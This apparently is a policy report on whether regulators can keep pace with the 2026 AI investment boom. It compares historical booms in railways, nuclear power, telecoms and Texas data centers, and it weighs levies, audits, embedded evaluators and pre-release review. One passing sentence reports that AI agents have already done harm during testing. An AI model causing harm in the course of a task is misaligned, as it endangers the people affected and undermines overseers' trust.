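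Governments can also count chips, which they can't do with ideas. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to export licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then. An official can use such a list to start estimating how much computing power a Chinese company could gain from American exports, but has no comparable record of the algorithms the company has learned.

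However, the list misses smuggled chips. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, a loophole the Commerce Department addressed only in November.

A regulator can know where chips are without knowing whether they are training a new model or serving customers. The attack on Hugging Face began inside one of the most closely watched companies in the world. To learn what happens inside a company, a regulator needs records from that company, so it still has to rely on the company's information.

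Regulators can monitor frontier AI more easily when development is concentrated in a few firms and requires large amounts of compute. Higher investment helps them only by making frontier training too expensive for small firms and too large to hide. If cheap models catch up, as predicted in the "meek models" argument, regulators will have to watch many more developers.

### Companies that can pay

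Rich companies can afford compliance staff, outside audits and regulatory fees. A 0.1% fee on the hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending would raise $794 million, almost 80 times CAISI's budget. Drug companies already pay for a significant part of the US government's reviews of their medicines. A similar arrangement for AI could let a regulator's budget grow with the industry without a yearly dispute over taxpayers' money.

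Von Knebel warns that drug regulators' dependence on fees has coincided with faster approvals but also with more drugs being withdrawn for safety reasons after reaching the market, though this doesn't prove that the fees caused the withdrawals. The risk is probably smaller if the law sets the fee and the agency receives it even when it rejects a product. If the fee were based on companies' capital spending or revenue, the agency would lose money in a bust, just when companies might be cutting their own safety work.

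Compliance costs can also increase market concentration. A $10 million bill for tests and paperwork is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, and 20% for one that earns $50 million. If a rule drives out the smaller company, regulators have fewer firms to watch, but the remaining firms have more power to resist oversight.

Companies' ability to pay comes from their individual size and revenue, so it depends more on how concentrated the industry is than on the investment share. It helps regulators only if a legislature requires the companies to pay.

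### Voters and the midterms

As companies build more data centers, more voters live near one or expect to. Higher electricity bills and construction noise could turn an obscure technology into an issue politicians have to address. This effect depends on the investment share, because people notice the physical buildings, and also on where companies build them.

Public support for rules was high before the election. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to support a candidate who favored stricter guardrails.

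Opposition to data centers had also begun to change local law. More than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before the midterms, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). On election day, 3 November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting the centers, including outright bans in 11 Ohio municipalities.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress from the Republicans, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Some of the winners had made data centers central to their campaigns. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on building them and defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had called the state the "epicenter of AI development" before announcing a halt to new permits. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* also cites the Ohio Senate race, where Sherrod Brown attacked his opponent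 for supporting tax breaks for data center developers.

The main evidence about voters' reasons is a survey by the research firm SSRS. SSRS interviewed about 75,000 voters across the country before the election and on election day, and about 25,000 more in person in 15 states, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*. It ran the survey for the Associated Press and several television networks together, so similar findings from NBC and CBS don't independently confirm each other.

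| Subject | Answers reported by NBC |
|---|---|
| Data centers as a factor in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| A new data center in the voter's community | 76% opposed |
| AI's effect on society | Two-thirds expected more harm than help |

News reports differ on whether the first question was about data centers alone or about data centers and AI.

The 56% who called the issue crucial or major may not have voted differently because of it. Voters can call several issues crucial, and many who were angry about data centers would have voted for a Democrat anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says the issue was not the most crucial one. A second CBS News report (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump and says frustration about the economy helped the Democrats. Wiblin guesses that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest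 reason for the backlash against Republicans.

The Conversation offers somewhat better evidence of an effect. In its August survey of 1,000 adults, people who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But supporting a Democratic candidate could have led some of them to oppose data centers, since voters often adopt the views of candidates they like.

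Opposition to data centers also doesn't show that voters want AI development to slow down. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of Trump's "MAGA" supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% of them would support a data center within 10 miles of their home. In The Conversation's survey, 28% of respondents gave the environment as a reason for opposing data centers, and 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Many of these people might object just as strongly to other industrial sites, such as a steelworks.

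Local bans on data centers are a poor substitute for regulation of frontier models. They could slow AI development a little by making construction harder, but a developer can build in another town, and rejecting a data center doesn't teach a zoning board how to test a model.

The new Congress could do more, starting in January. Its committees can order companies to hand over documents and question executives under oath, powers that CAISSI lacks. Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies and Nvidia. Passing a law will be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats have 56. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could attract enough Republicans to reach 60. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if all Democrats voted together, they would need 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives.

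### Capacity and political will

The AI investment boom affects political will and regulatory capacity differently. Political will is elected leaders' readiness to give regulators powers and money, and to let them use both. Faster releases, higher industry pay and reliance on companies' information all reduce what a regulator can do, even if every politician supports it. Dependence on AI spending mostly reduces political will, while public anger about data centers mostly increases it. Lobbying and campaign money affect political will first, then reduce capacity if they block a budget or a legal power.

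Most of the harm to regulators' capacity happens without anyone deciding on it, while the benefits usually require a decision. Experts leave for companies that offer more money, and tests go out of date when new models appear. But rich companies don't pay regulatory fees until a law requires them to, and inspectors can't enter even a visible data center until someone gives them the right. Without new political will, heavy investment therefore probably does weaken regulators, as premise 5 claims.

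How much heavy investment weakens regulators depends strongly on the government. The American and British testing bodies face the same models and compete with the same employers for staff, but the British one has about eight times the budget. National politics explains that gap better than the global investment boom does. The United States also has a much higher AI investment share, so its lower spending on oversight might partly reflect greater dependence on AI. But two countries are too few to separate that effect from their other differences.

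Political will can also take years to turn into regulatory capacity. ChatGPT's popularity prompted EU rules that the EU's AI Office could not enforce until three years and eight months after ChatGPT came out. American voters' anger in November 2026 could fade before Congress gives regulators more staff or legal powers, particularly if companies move their data centers away from the towns that object most.

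## How regulators fared in earlier investment booms

Suppose an agency can review 100 projects a year, and an investment boom raises the number of proposals to 150 a year. If companies need the agency's permission before they build, the backlog grows by 50 projects a year, and after two years a new applicant waits about a year. If companies don't need permission, all 150 projects go ahead and the agency never reviews 50 of them.

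This suggests the hypothesis that an overloaded regulator slows an industry that needs approval before acting, and misses problems in one that doesn't. AI is in both situations, because American data centers usually need permits and a grid connection, while developers can normally release a new model without a license.

The hypothesis could easily be wrong, because the agency could instead spend a third less time on each project. Nobody would wait, but the agency would overlook more in every project. British railways, American nuclear power and American telecoms give some idea of what overloaded regulators do in practice, and data centers in Texas are a current example.

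### British railways, 1844–1847

In the 1840s a British company needed its own act of Parliament to build a railway, mainly because it had to buy land from unwilling owners. Railway investment peaked at 6–7% of GDP. Parliament had 248 railway bills before it in 1845, according to Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, and members thought that number unmanageable. By the end of the year promoters had registered more than 1,400 schemes and deposited nearly 700 for the next session, almost three times the 1845 number.

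The Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, had tried to prepare for this. In 1844 it formed a five-member railway board under its vice-president, the Earl of Dalhousie, to examine each scheme before Parliament did. The railway board could only advise. In a February 1845 speech recorded in Hansard, Dalhousie explained that parliamentary committees could reject its reports, that it had no power to summon witnesses, and that the House of Commons had told it to ignore private interests.

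The board was receiving papers at a rate of 9,000 a year, or about 30 every working day. Rival promoters kept asking for second and third meetings to answer each other. Dalhousie refused most of these requests. He said that if he had granted them, ten departments with ten times as long could not have got through the work.

The board started examining schemes in the second week of December 1844. According to Hansard, Lord Monteagle thought by 20 February 1845 that it couldn't possibly have considered each case properly, and four days later Earl Fitzwilliam asked whether its advice would reach Parliament before members had to decide.

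The board's results were better than its critics expected. In July 1845 Dalhousie reported that it had judged 247 schemes, with nearly 8,000 miles of track (Hansard's *Railways and the Board of Trade*). The Commons had by then decided on 151 of them. It had agreed with the board on 123 and disagreed on 15, and Dalhousie didn't explain the other 13. Agreement in at least 81% of cases makes it hard to argue that the workload had ruined the board's judgment, though it doesn't prove that the board was right, since members had its reports in front of them.

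In the same speech Dalhousie announced that the board would stop reporting on the merits of railway schemes, citing changed circumstances and the feeling in Parliament. Critics had accused the board of working in secret, leaking decisions to share dealers and favoring certain companies. One member had owned railway shares but sold them three months before the board began its examinations. The Board of Trade could still warn Parliament when a bill affected the public interest, but it no longer had to choose between competing lines (Hansard's *Business of the Session*).

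The regulator lost its most important function midway through the boom, a few months before the surge in new schemes. Railway share prices, which had doubled since 1843, peaked that autumn and then fell sharply, according to the website Railway Mania.

Companies still needed Parliament's permission in 1846, but the long queue that the hypothesis predicts did not form. A Commons committee decided not to restrict the bills or select among them, the two houses divided the work, and Parliament passed more than 250 railway acts that year. It could handle the bills because it had hundreds of members who could sit on committees, and because it was not required to examine each line as carefully as before.

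Many of the railway schemes were in trouble by then. Dalhousie told the Lords in April 1846 that the rush was raising the price of materials and labor and making money scarce for every trade. Companies struggled to collect the instalments that shareholders owed on their shares. Share prices had once risen as a bill advanced, but now they fell, because its passage would commit shareholders to paying for a railway they no longer wanted.

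Some Scottish companies got their bills through committee and immediately called meetings to discuss how to give up. This was very difficult because the law required every shareholder to consent. One company had a deposit of £100,000 and had spent only about £10,000, but a few holdouts stopped it from returning the rest. The government proposed a sensible reform, but only after the crash had begun. It would have let a majority of shareholders dissolve a company, and halted a bill if most of the company's shareholders asked.

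Railways that Parliament had approved still had accidents. The government's railway inspector, General Pasley, who had also sat on Dalhousie's board, approved an iron bridge over the River Dee at Chester in the autumn of 1846. It collapsed under a train the following May, killing five people. Overwork may have contributed little to the collapse, because engineers of the time did not understand how a long cast-iron girder could fail. A larger staff with the same knowledge would probably have approved the bridge too.

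### American nuclear power, 1965–1975

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) two jobs, to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. American utilities needed a permit from the AEC to build a reactor and a license to run it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later replaced the AEC as regulator, describes the aim of regulation in its *History* as protecting the public without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". In 1961 the AEC moved its regulators out of the general manager's office, but the same commissioners remained responsible for both jobs.

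Utilities then ordered a total of about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, up from seven in 1965. The reactors also got much larger before anyone had experience running large ones. In 1965 the biggest commercial reactor operating in the United States produced less than 300 megawatts. The next year the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, ordered two of more than 1,000 megawatts each for its Browns Ferry site in Alabama.

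The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%. Each employee therefore had much more to do:

7 ÷ 1.5 = 4.7 times as much work per employee

The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. The hypothesis predicts a delay, but this one was surprisingly small for such an overload. Reviewers could save some time when a new application resembled an old one, and they left some difficult questions for later.

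One of these was emergency cooling. If a large pipe broke, a reactor's emergency system had to get water to the fuel before it melted. Larger reactors had more heat to remove. Small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 raised doubts about whether the water would reach the fuel in time. By then, the AEC had allowed construction of dozens of large reactors. The agency held hearings in 1972 and 1973 and adopted stricter rules at the end of 1973.

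Some of the delay came from a legal mistake rather than a shortage of staff. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC wasn't taking proper account of environmental harm at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The AEC had to rewrite its procedures, and licensing slowed sharply in the meantime.

The delays did not stop the boom either. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, more than in any earlier year. Orders fell to four in 1975, after the oil crisis slowed the growth of electricity demand and higher interest rates made reactors more expensive to finance. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. Regulation added to costs, especially when new rules forced changes to half-built plants. Economists still disagree about how much of the collapse regulation explains.

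Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in October 1974. In January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another agency took over research and promotion. This removed a conflict of interest, but reactor orders collapsed the year the NRC opened, so the reform, like the British winding-up law, came too late to help during the rush.

Two months later, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at Browns Ferry set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled the emergency cooling systems of a reactor that the AEC had licensed less than two years earlier. Cables for several safety systems ran close together, so a single fire could damage them all. The AEC had reviewed the plant before construction and again before operation without requiring a design that prevented this.

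Nuclear power therefore fits the first half of the hypothesis moderately well and the second half badly. Utilities had to wait longer for permission, and the regulator still missed serious problems. A better-staffed AEC might have caught the cable problem, because spotting it required no new science. Emergency cooling was harder to assess because reviewers needed experiments that nobody had completed.

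### American telecoms, 1996–2002

Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to make it easier for companies to enter new telecoms markets. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had around 2,000 staff, had to write the detailed rules. Congress gave it six months for the most important ones, on local telephone competition. The FCC met the deadline in August 1996 with an order of about 700 pages.

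Local telephone companies and state regulators sued the FCC. An appeals court suspended key parts of the order within months, and the Supreme Court restored most of the FCC's authority only in January 1999, so companies spent more than two years of the boom unsure which rules would apply. Extra staff at the FCC could not have shortened that wait by much.

Companies laying long-distance fiber mostly didn't need the FCC's approval for each new route, though they still needed local rights of way. Telecoms investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, and companies laid far more fiber than their customers could use. The companies relied partly on a claim, popular with executives at the telecoms company WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The Commerce Department repeated the claim in a 1998 report.

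Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that year that traffic was roughly doubling every *year*. The difference compounds very quickly:

- Doubling every 100 days is 2^3.65, or about 12.5-fold growth a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold.
- Doubling every year gives eightfold growth over three years.

A government that collected traffic figures from the network owners could have checked the claim easily. Instead, the Commerce Department passed on the industry's number. This resembles the information capture that von Knebel worries about in AI, although here the companies seem to have misled themselves and their investors as well.

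WorldCom also published false accounts. In June 2002 it admitted that it had wrongly recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as capital investment. These costs were fees for using other companies' networks, and recording them this way made both its profits and the boom in capital spending look larger than they were. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy the following month with more than $100 billion of assets on its books. Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC, told the Senate that the industry had lost about half a million jobs and $2 trillion in market value.

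This fits the second half of the hypothesis, but the FCC's workload is a poor explanation. WorldCom's auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission were responsible for checking the company's accounts, not the FCC. Nor had Congress asked the FCC to prevent companies from laying too much fiber, since the 1996 Act relied on competition to sort good investments from bad ones. With the same responsibilities, a regulator with ten times the staff would have missed the same problems.

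Some parts of the telecoms industry did need permission, which allows a comparison within a single boom. The regional Bell companies, which dominated local calls, had to get the FCC's approval state by state before offering long-distance service to their local customers. The first approval, for Bell Atlantic in New York, came in December 1999, almost four years after the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The FCC had rejected several earlier applications because it found that the companies had not opened their local networks to competitors. It had only 90 days to decide each application, so overload wasn't the main reason for the delay.

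Mobile companies needed licenses to use radio frequencies. NextWave, a start-up, bid about $4.7 billion for licenses in a 1996 auction that let small companies pay in instalments. It filed for bankruptcy two years later, and litigation tied up the frequencies until 2003. The permission system both missed a problem and caused delay, because the FCC granted the licenses without making sure that NextWave could pay for them. Parliament had made much the same mistake with railway companies.

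### Texas data centers, 2026

Large data centers that want power from the main Texas grid have to go through its operator, ERCOT, which the state's Public Utility Commission oversees. In June 2026, when regulators approved a new process for handling large users' connection requests, the queue stood at 438 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By 3 August it had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The grid's record peak demand is 91 gigawatts, set on 22 July (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

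Developers will never build most of the projects in the queue. Thomas Gleeson, the commission's chairman, said in June that much of the load would not come to Texas (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). A 2025 state law now makes applicants prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. British promoters in 1845 were also keen to register schemes they couldn't finance. Speculative applications cost little to file, but a regulator has to spend time on them before it can tell which are real.

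Under its new process, ERCOT groups projects into batches and studies how much power the grid can supply to each. The first batch included 362 projects with 191.8 gigawatts of demand and left out another 373 with more than 300 gigawatts, according to Weber (2026), in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*. ERCOT soon fell behind schedule because the volume of technical data was too large for it to tell applicants about faults by the 7 August deadline (Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026)).

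On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to audit every data center in the queue before any more could move forward. ERCOT postponed its study of the first batch. One reason Abbott gave in his letter was that some data centers had not answered an earlier survey (Office of the Texas Governor). The commission had asked 377 companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied (Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*).

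The pause had large gaps, exempting projects outside ERCOT's territory and those with their own power supply. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centers might face delays. On 20 August the commission let ERCOT classify projects conditionally while the audit continued. Galaxy (2026), a data center developer, announced that five of its projects had received these classifications and that an 830-megawatt expansion approved in January was still on schedule for 2028.

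Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits on 21 September. Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, then noticed that the state's environmental agency was still approving some construction permits for data centers. The agency said it suspended those permits. It also shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications so that staff could check them, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune report carried by La Nación. The automated system had been saving staff time, but it could not reliably identify data centers when the policy changed.

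The agency returned to normal reviews on 16 November, eight weeks after Abbott's letter and two weeks after he lost the election. ERCOT had told Abbott's office that it had finished collecting information on how the projects would affect communities, but had not published its findings. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

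By 3 December, 95% of the projects in the audit had responded (KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026)). The questionnaire had more than 250 questions and went to about 465 projects, so ERCOT could have more than 100,000 answers to analyze. It plans to finish by 10 December and discuss the results with the commission a week later. If it finishes on time, the audit will have taken a little over four months. Gina Hinojosa, who takes office as governor on 19 January, has promised a moratorium of her own, and legislators have already filed several bills.

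It is still unclear how much overload has slowed data centers in Texas. ERCOT missed one deadline because it had too much data to check, but Abbott ordered the wider pause under pressure from voters. In mid-August, the deadline for the results of ERCOT's first batch study was still 9 April 2027, although ERCOT warned that it might ask for more time. Construction already under way mostly continued. According to Kern, Epoch AI estimates that the last two of eight buildings at a huge campus in Abilene came online around the start of November.

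Only 7% of companies answered the commission's survey, but 95% of projects answered ERCOT's after Abbott threatened to refuse them a grid connection. The surveys covered somewhat different groups, so the comparison isn't exact, but the threat is the most likely explanation for such a large difference. The commission could have gotten answers without more staff if it had controlled something the companies wanted.

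Most of the cooperation ended once the threat was gone. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual answers, and only six had agreed by 3 December. It will not name those that refuse. Some developers objected to revealing their exact locations, so ERCOT offered to publish only the county.

### What overload did with and without prior permission

| Industry | Permission needed | Delay | Problems missed |
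|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Act of Parliament, then inspection | Little, despite the flood of bills | Companies without money, a weak bridge |
| US nuclear power | Construction permit, then operating license | Permits took 50% longer | Vulnerable cables, doubts about emergency cooling |
| US long-distance fiber | Mostly none from the FCC | Little | Excess capacity, false accounts |
| US Bell companies' entry into long distance | FCC approval for each state | Almost four years to the first approval, mostly not from overload | None as serious |
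| Texas data centers | Grid connection and environmental permits | Months for some projects, mostly by political order | Too early to tell |

Earlier booms give limited support to the claim that industries needing permission slow down when their regulators are overloaded. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the clearest case, but even there the wait for approval grew much less than the workload. Parliament was at least as overloaded and still approved the railways.

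The difference may come from who controls the standard of review. Parliament could examine each bill less closely, and it faced no penalty if a railway failed. The AEC had less freedom to hurry because courts could overturn a careless decision. ERCOT faces a physical limit, because connecting too much demand could cause blackouts. Politicians can remove even that restraint by changing the rules, but they would be blamed for any resulting blackouts.

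Nobody in government checked the forecasts behind the fiber boom. But regulators also missed serious problems in railways and nuclear power, where projects needed prior approval, so requiring approval doesn't guarantee a good inspection. An overloaded agency can approve a project it hasn't understood. Approval may even do harm if it makes investors or the public less careful, which was one of the complaints against Dalhousie's board.

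Regulators' power to withhold permission was most useful for getting information. British promoters had to hand over their plans before Parliament would consider them, reactor builders had to submit their designs, and Texan developers answered 250 questions when they needed permission. The FCC and the Commerce Department had no similar leverage to get traffic data from fiber companies. Overload weakens a regulator's ability to get information less than it weakens the quality of review, because a regulator can demand documents from 500 companies almost as easily as from 50 but needs more staff to read them.

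Texas had this leverage over data centers but didn't use it to learn about AI. In his directive, Abbott asked about power, water, noise, subsidies and ownership, but not about the models that the data centers would train or run. Requiring approval before a model's release would give regulators similar leverage over developers, but the AEC's experience suggests that approval would mean little if reviewers lacked time or adequate tests.

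An overloaded permit office can also limit how much investment an industry can absorb, since more applications then only lengthen the queue. But AI companies can get around some of these queues, so permit delays slow AI less than they slowed nuclear power, where every utility in the country needed the same agency's approval.

### Limits of the comparison

Four cases can't establish a general rule, especially when they were chosen because their regulators are known to have struggled. Booms that regulators handled well leave less of a record. All four cases also come from Britain or the United States, where courts and legislatures have an unusual amount of power over regulators.

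COVID-19 vaccines show that requiring prior permission from an overloaded regulator does not always cause a long wait. The US government committed more than $10 billion to developing and buying them in 2020, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to review them while also dealing with many new tests and treatments. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for emergency authorization on 20 November and received it three weeks later, on 11 December. Despite the speed, the FDA had results from a trial of about 44,000 people.

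The FDA reviewed COVID-19 vaccines quickly by giving them priority over other work and by following the trials before the applications arrived. Some of the strain fell on its other duties, since the agency had postponed most routine factory inspections in spring 2020. The vaccine review shows that a regulator that must approve products before sale can move very quickly when it already has expertise, money and strong political support. AI regulators could arrange early access to data more easily than they could reproduce the political unity of a pandemic.

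It is also hard to separate the effects of regulators' overload from those of other events. Nuclear orders collapsed during an oil crisis, British railway shares fell as money became scarce, legal challenges to telecoms regulation lasted years, and Texas elected a new governor during the audit. There are too few cases to control for these influences statistically, and knowing how each boom ended makes it easy to find an explanation that fits.

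Conclusions about Texas are especially tentative because ERCOT hasn't published its findings and the next governor's policy may be very different from Abbott's. The 2026 pause would look like strong evidence that requiring permission slows investment if it became a long moratorium, but like a brief interruption if Texas reopened quickly.

The regulated technologies also changed at very different speeds. A railway bill delayed by a year in 1846 would still have described an ordinary railway, but a year-long review of an AI model would be out of date before it ended. Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI, because utilities ordered reactors several times larger than any they had run. However, the AEC's reviewers could study a design for years before anyone loaded fuel, whereas AI agents have already done harm during testing.

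## Ways to bring regulatory capacity and pace closer together

Governments can narrow the gap by raising regulators' capacity or by slowing AI development. Most proposals before the US Congress in late 2026 would raise capacity, while the best-known calls to slow down have come from inside the industry. Some measures, such as a mandatory review before release, do both, because they give the government information about a model and make the developer wait.

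### Larger budgets

The simplest proposal is to give more money to CAISSI, which was called CAISI when members of Congress drafted their bills. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. It would also let the center charge fees and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

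The separate bill that would give the center $20 million a year has advanced further. In committee, Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he didn't think anyone could yet know how much the center needed (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. The bill's backers include the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association (House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*). A bigger center poses little threat to technology companies because it can't give them orders.

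The center might not receive even $100 million, because an authorization only permits spending and Congress decides the actual amount each year. The main objection is that money alone gives the center no power over developers.

Governments can also spend money to limit the harm AI does when regulators miss something. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, the agency that helps defend hospitals, water systems and power grids from cyberattacks (MeriTalk). That is $77 million more than the year before, and the increase alone is over seven times the testing center's budget. The funding could reduce the harm from evaluators' mistakes, though it wouldn't help anyone evaluate a model.

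### A 0.1% levy

Fees from industry could raise far more than Congress is likely to give the testing center. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and a drug company pays more than $4 million to have the government review a typical new medicine. A levy of 0.1% on $800 billion of capital spending would raise:

0.1% × $800 billion = $800 million = 80 × the center's $10 million budget

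Companies could easily afford the levy. It would be $8.2 million for the $8.2 billion campus that Van Nieuwerburgh describes. Idle computing equipment at that campus wastes about $3 million a day, so the levy would cost about as much as a three-day construction delay.

Spending the money well would be harder. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, half the levy would pay for 1,000 of them. An agency that started with 50 staff and doubled every year would need more than four years to reach 1,000, and for most of that time about half its staff would have been there less than a year. After Congress introduced drug review fees in 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), already a large agency, added around 600 people in five years.

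So a levy of 0.01%, which would raise $80 million, might be a better start. A larger levy could still be useful if the agency spent most of the money on computing and outside testing, or saved it for later.

Whether fees invite regulatory capture depends on how the fees are set. Congress renews the fees that drug companies pay the FDA every five years, after the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, including how quickly the agency will review applications. This gives companies regular influence over the agency that judges their products. A levy on capital spending, fixed by law, would avoid these negotiations.

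A levy on capital spending would fall on the wrong companies. Amazon would pay it on warehouses, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which own little hardware, would pay only indirectly, through higher rents. A levy on spending to develop AI would fit better. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, already defines such spending, but uses the definition to decide which developers to regulate. The only fee it would charge them covers the cost of keeping a register, which wouldn't pay for many testers.

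### Outside auditors

Governments can also require developers to pay for outside audits. Illinois has passed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would create a state register of auditors. The Associated Press reported in September that six technology companies had signed a White House accord that includes outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

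The FRONTIER Act goes furthest. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, hundreds of times as many as GPT-3 took, and sorts the bigger ones by their revenue and spending over three years:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
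| Outside checks | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety plan | The same, plus a report at least every six months on whether the plan is good enough |

A developer could pass the yearly audit by following a weak safety plan, so the six-monthly report matters more. Only a government-licensed organization could write the report, which would also cover models that a company uses internally but hasn't released.

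An advantage of these thresholds is that they bring more developers under supervision as investment grows. However, the regulator could only raise them. If the "meek models" argument is right and small budgets eventually become enough to build dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law to cover the developers of those models.

The usual objection to private auditors is that they may be lenient in order to keep their clients. WorldCom's auditors, for example, failed to catch its accounting fraud. The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers from making payment depend on an audit's results, and an auditing organization could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the organization would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone. Firms might be reluctant to accept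 the work without some protection, but this much protection gives them less to lose from a careless report.

Auditors can pay market salaries, which helps them recruit, but they don't increase the number of people who understand frontier models. They would hire from the same small group as developers and the government. The bill seems to allow for a shortage, since the six-monthly reports would not become compulsory until a year after the government licensed the first organization with room for a client. If officials used the full 180 days allowed for writing the licensing rules, the requirement would start at least 18 months after the bill became law.

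The bill would fine most violations up to $1 million a day, a third of the daily cost of leaving the equipment at one large campus idle. A developer might therefore find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop. The bill's emergency power is much stronger, because it would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

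Both large developers and safety advocates support audits, according to Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most of the disagreement is over state laws. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, argued that 50 different state laws would make the country fall behind China (FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

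Labor unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)), and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes (Lau and colleagues).

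### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic plans to give the evaluators desks, badges and laptops, and Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same (New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*).

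Placing four evaluators at each of the five frontier developers would take only 20 people, which even the American testing center could afford. It would also address the regulators' worst weakness, which is learning about incidents late. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, but only after they had good reason to believe that one had happened. An evaluator who could read the logs might notice an incident the developer had missed.

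The plan's weakness is that a company can withdraw access it gave voluntarily, and an evaluator who finds a problem can't make anyone fix it. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may also become reluctant to embarrass them. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at every nuclear plant, limits how long each inspector can stay at one site. Unlike the evaluators, these inspectors work for an agency that can shut the plant down.

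### Review before release

In June, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before wider release. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, responded that Anthropic had cooperated over Mythos but that the country couldn't trust every developer to do so.

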